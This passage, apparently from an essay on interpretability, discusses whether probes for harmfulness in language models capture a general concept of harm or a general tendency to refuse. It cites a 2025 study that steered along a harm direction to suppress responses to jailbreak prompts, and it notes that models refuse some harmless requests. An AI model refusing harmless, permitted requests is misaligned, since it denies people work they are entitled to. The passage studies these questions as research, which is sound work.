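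For harm, a company's list of prohibited uses can partly substitute for WordNet, because the company can decide which requests its models should refuse. The list is a reasonable answer key for a filter that enforces it, even if people disagree about what harm is, but it is less suitable for finding a general concept. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate probes for several subcategories of harm and found that their directions lay mostly in a low-dimensional space. Steering along the main direction in that space almost eliminated harmful responses to a set of jailbreak prompts, with a small loss of usefulness. A general concept of harm could explain this, but so could a general tendency to refuse. Using the same safe prompts for every probe could also make the directions look alike, as it could for refusal directions. To separate these explanations,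 researchers would need to hold out whole subcategories and include harmless requests that the model refuses.
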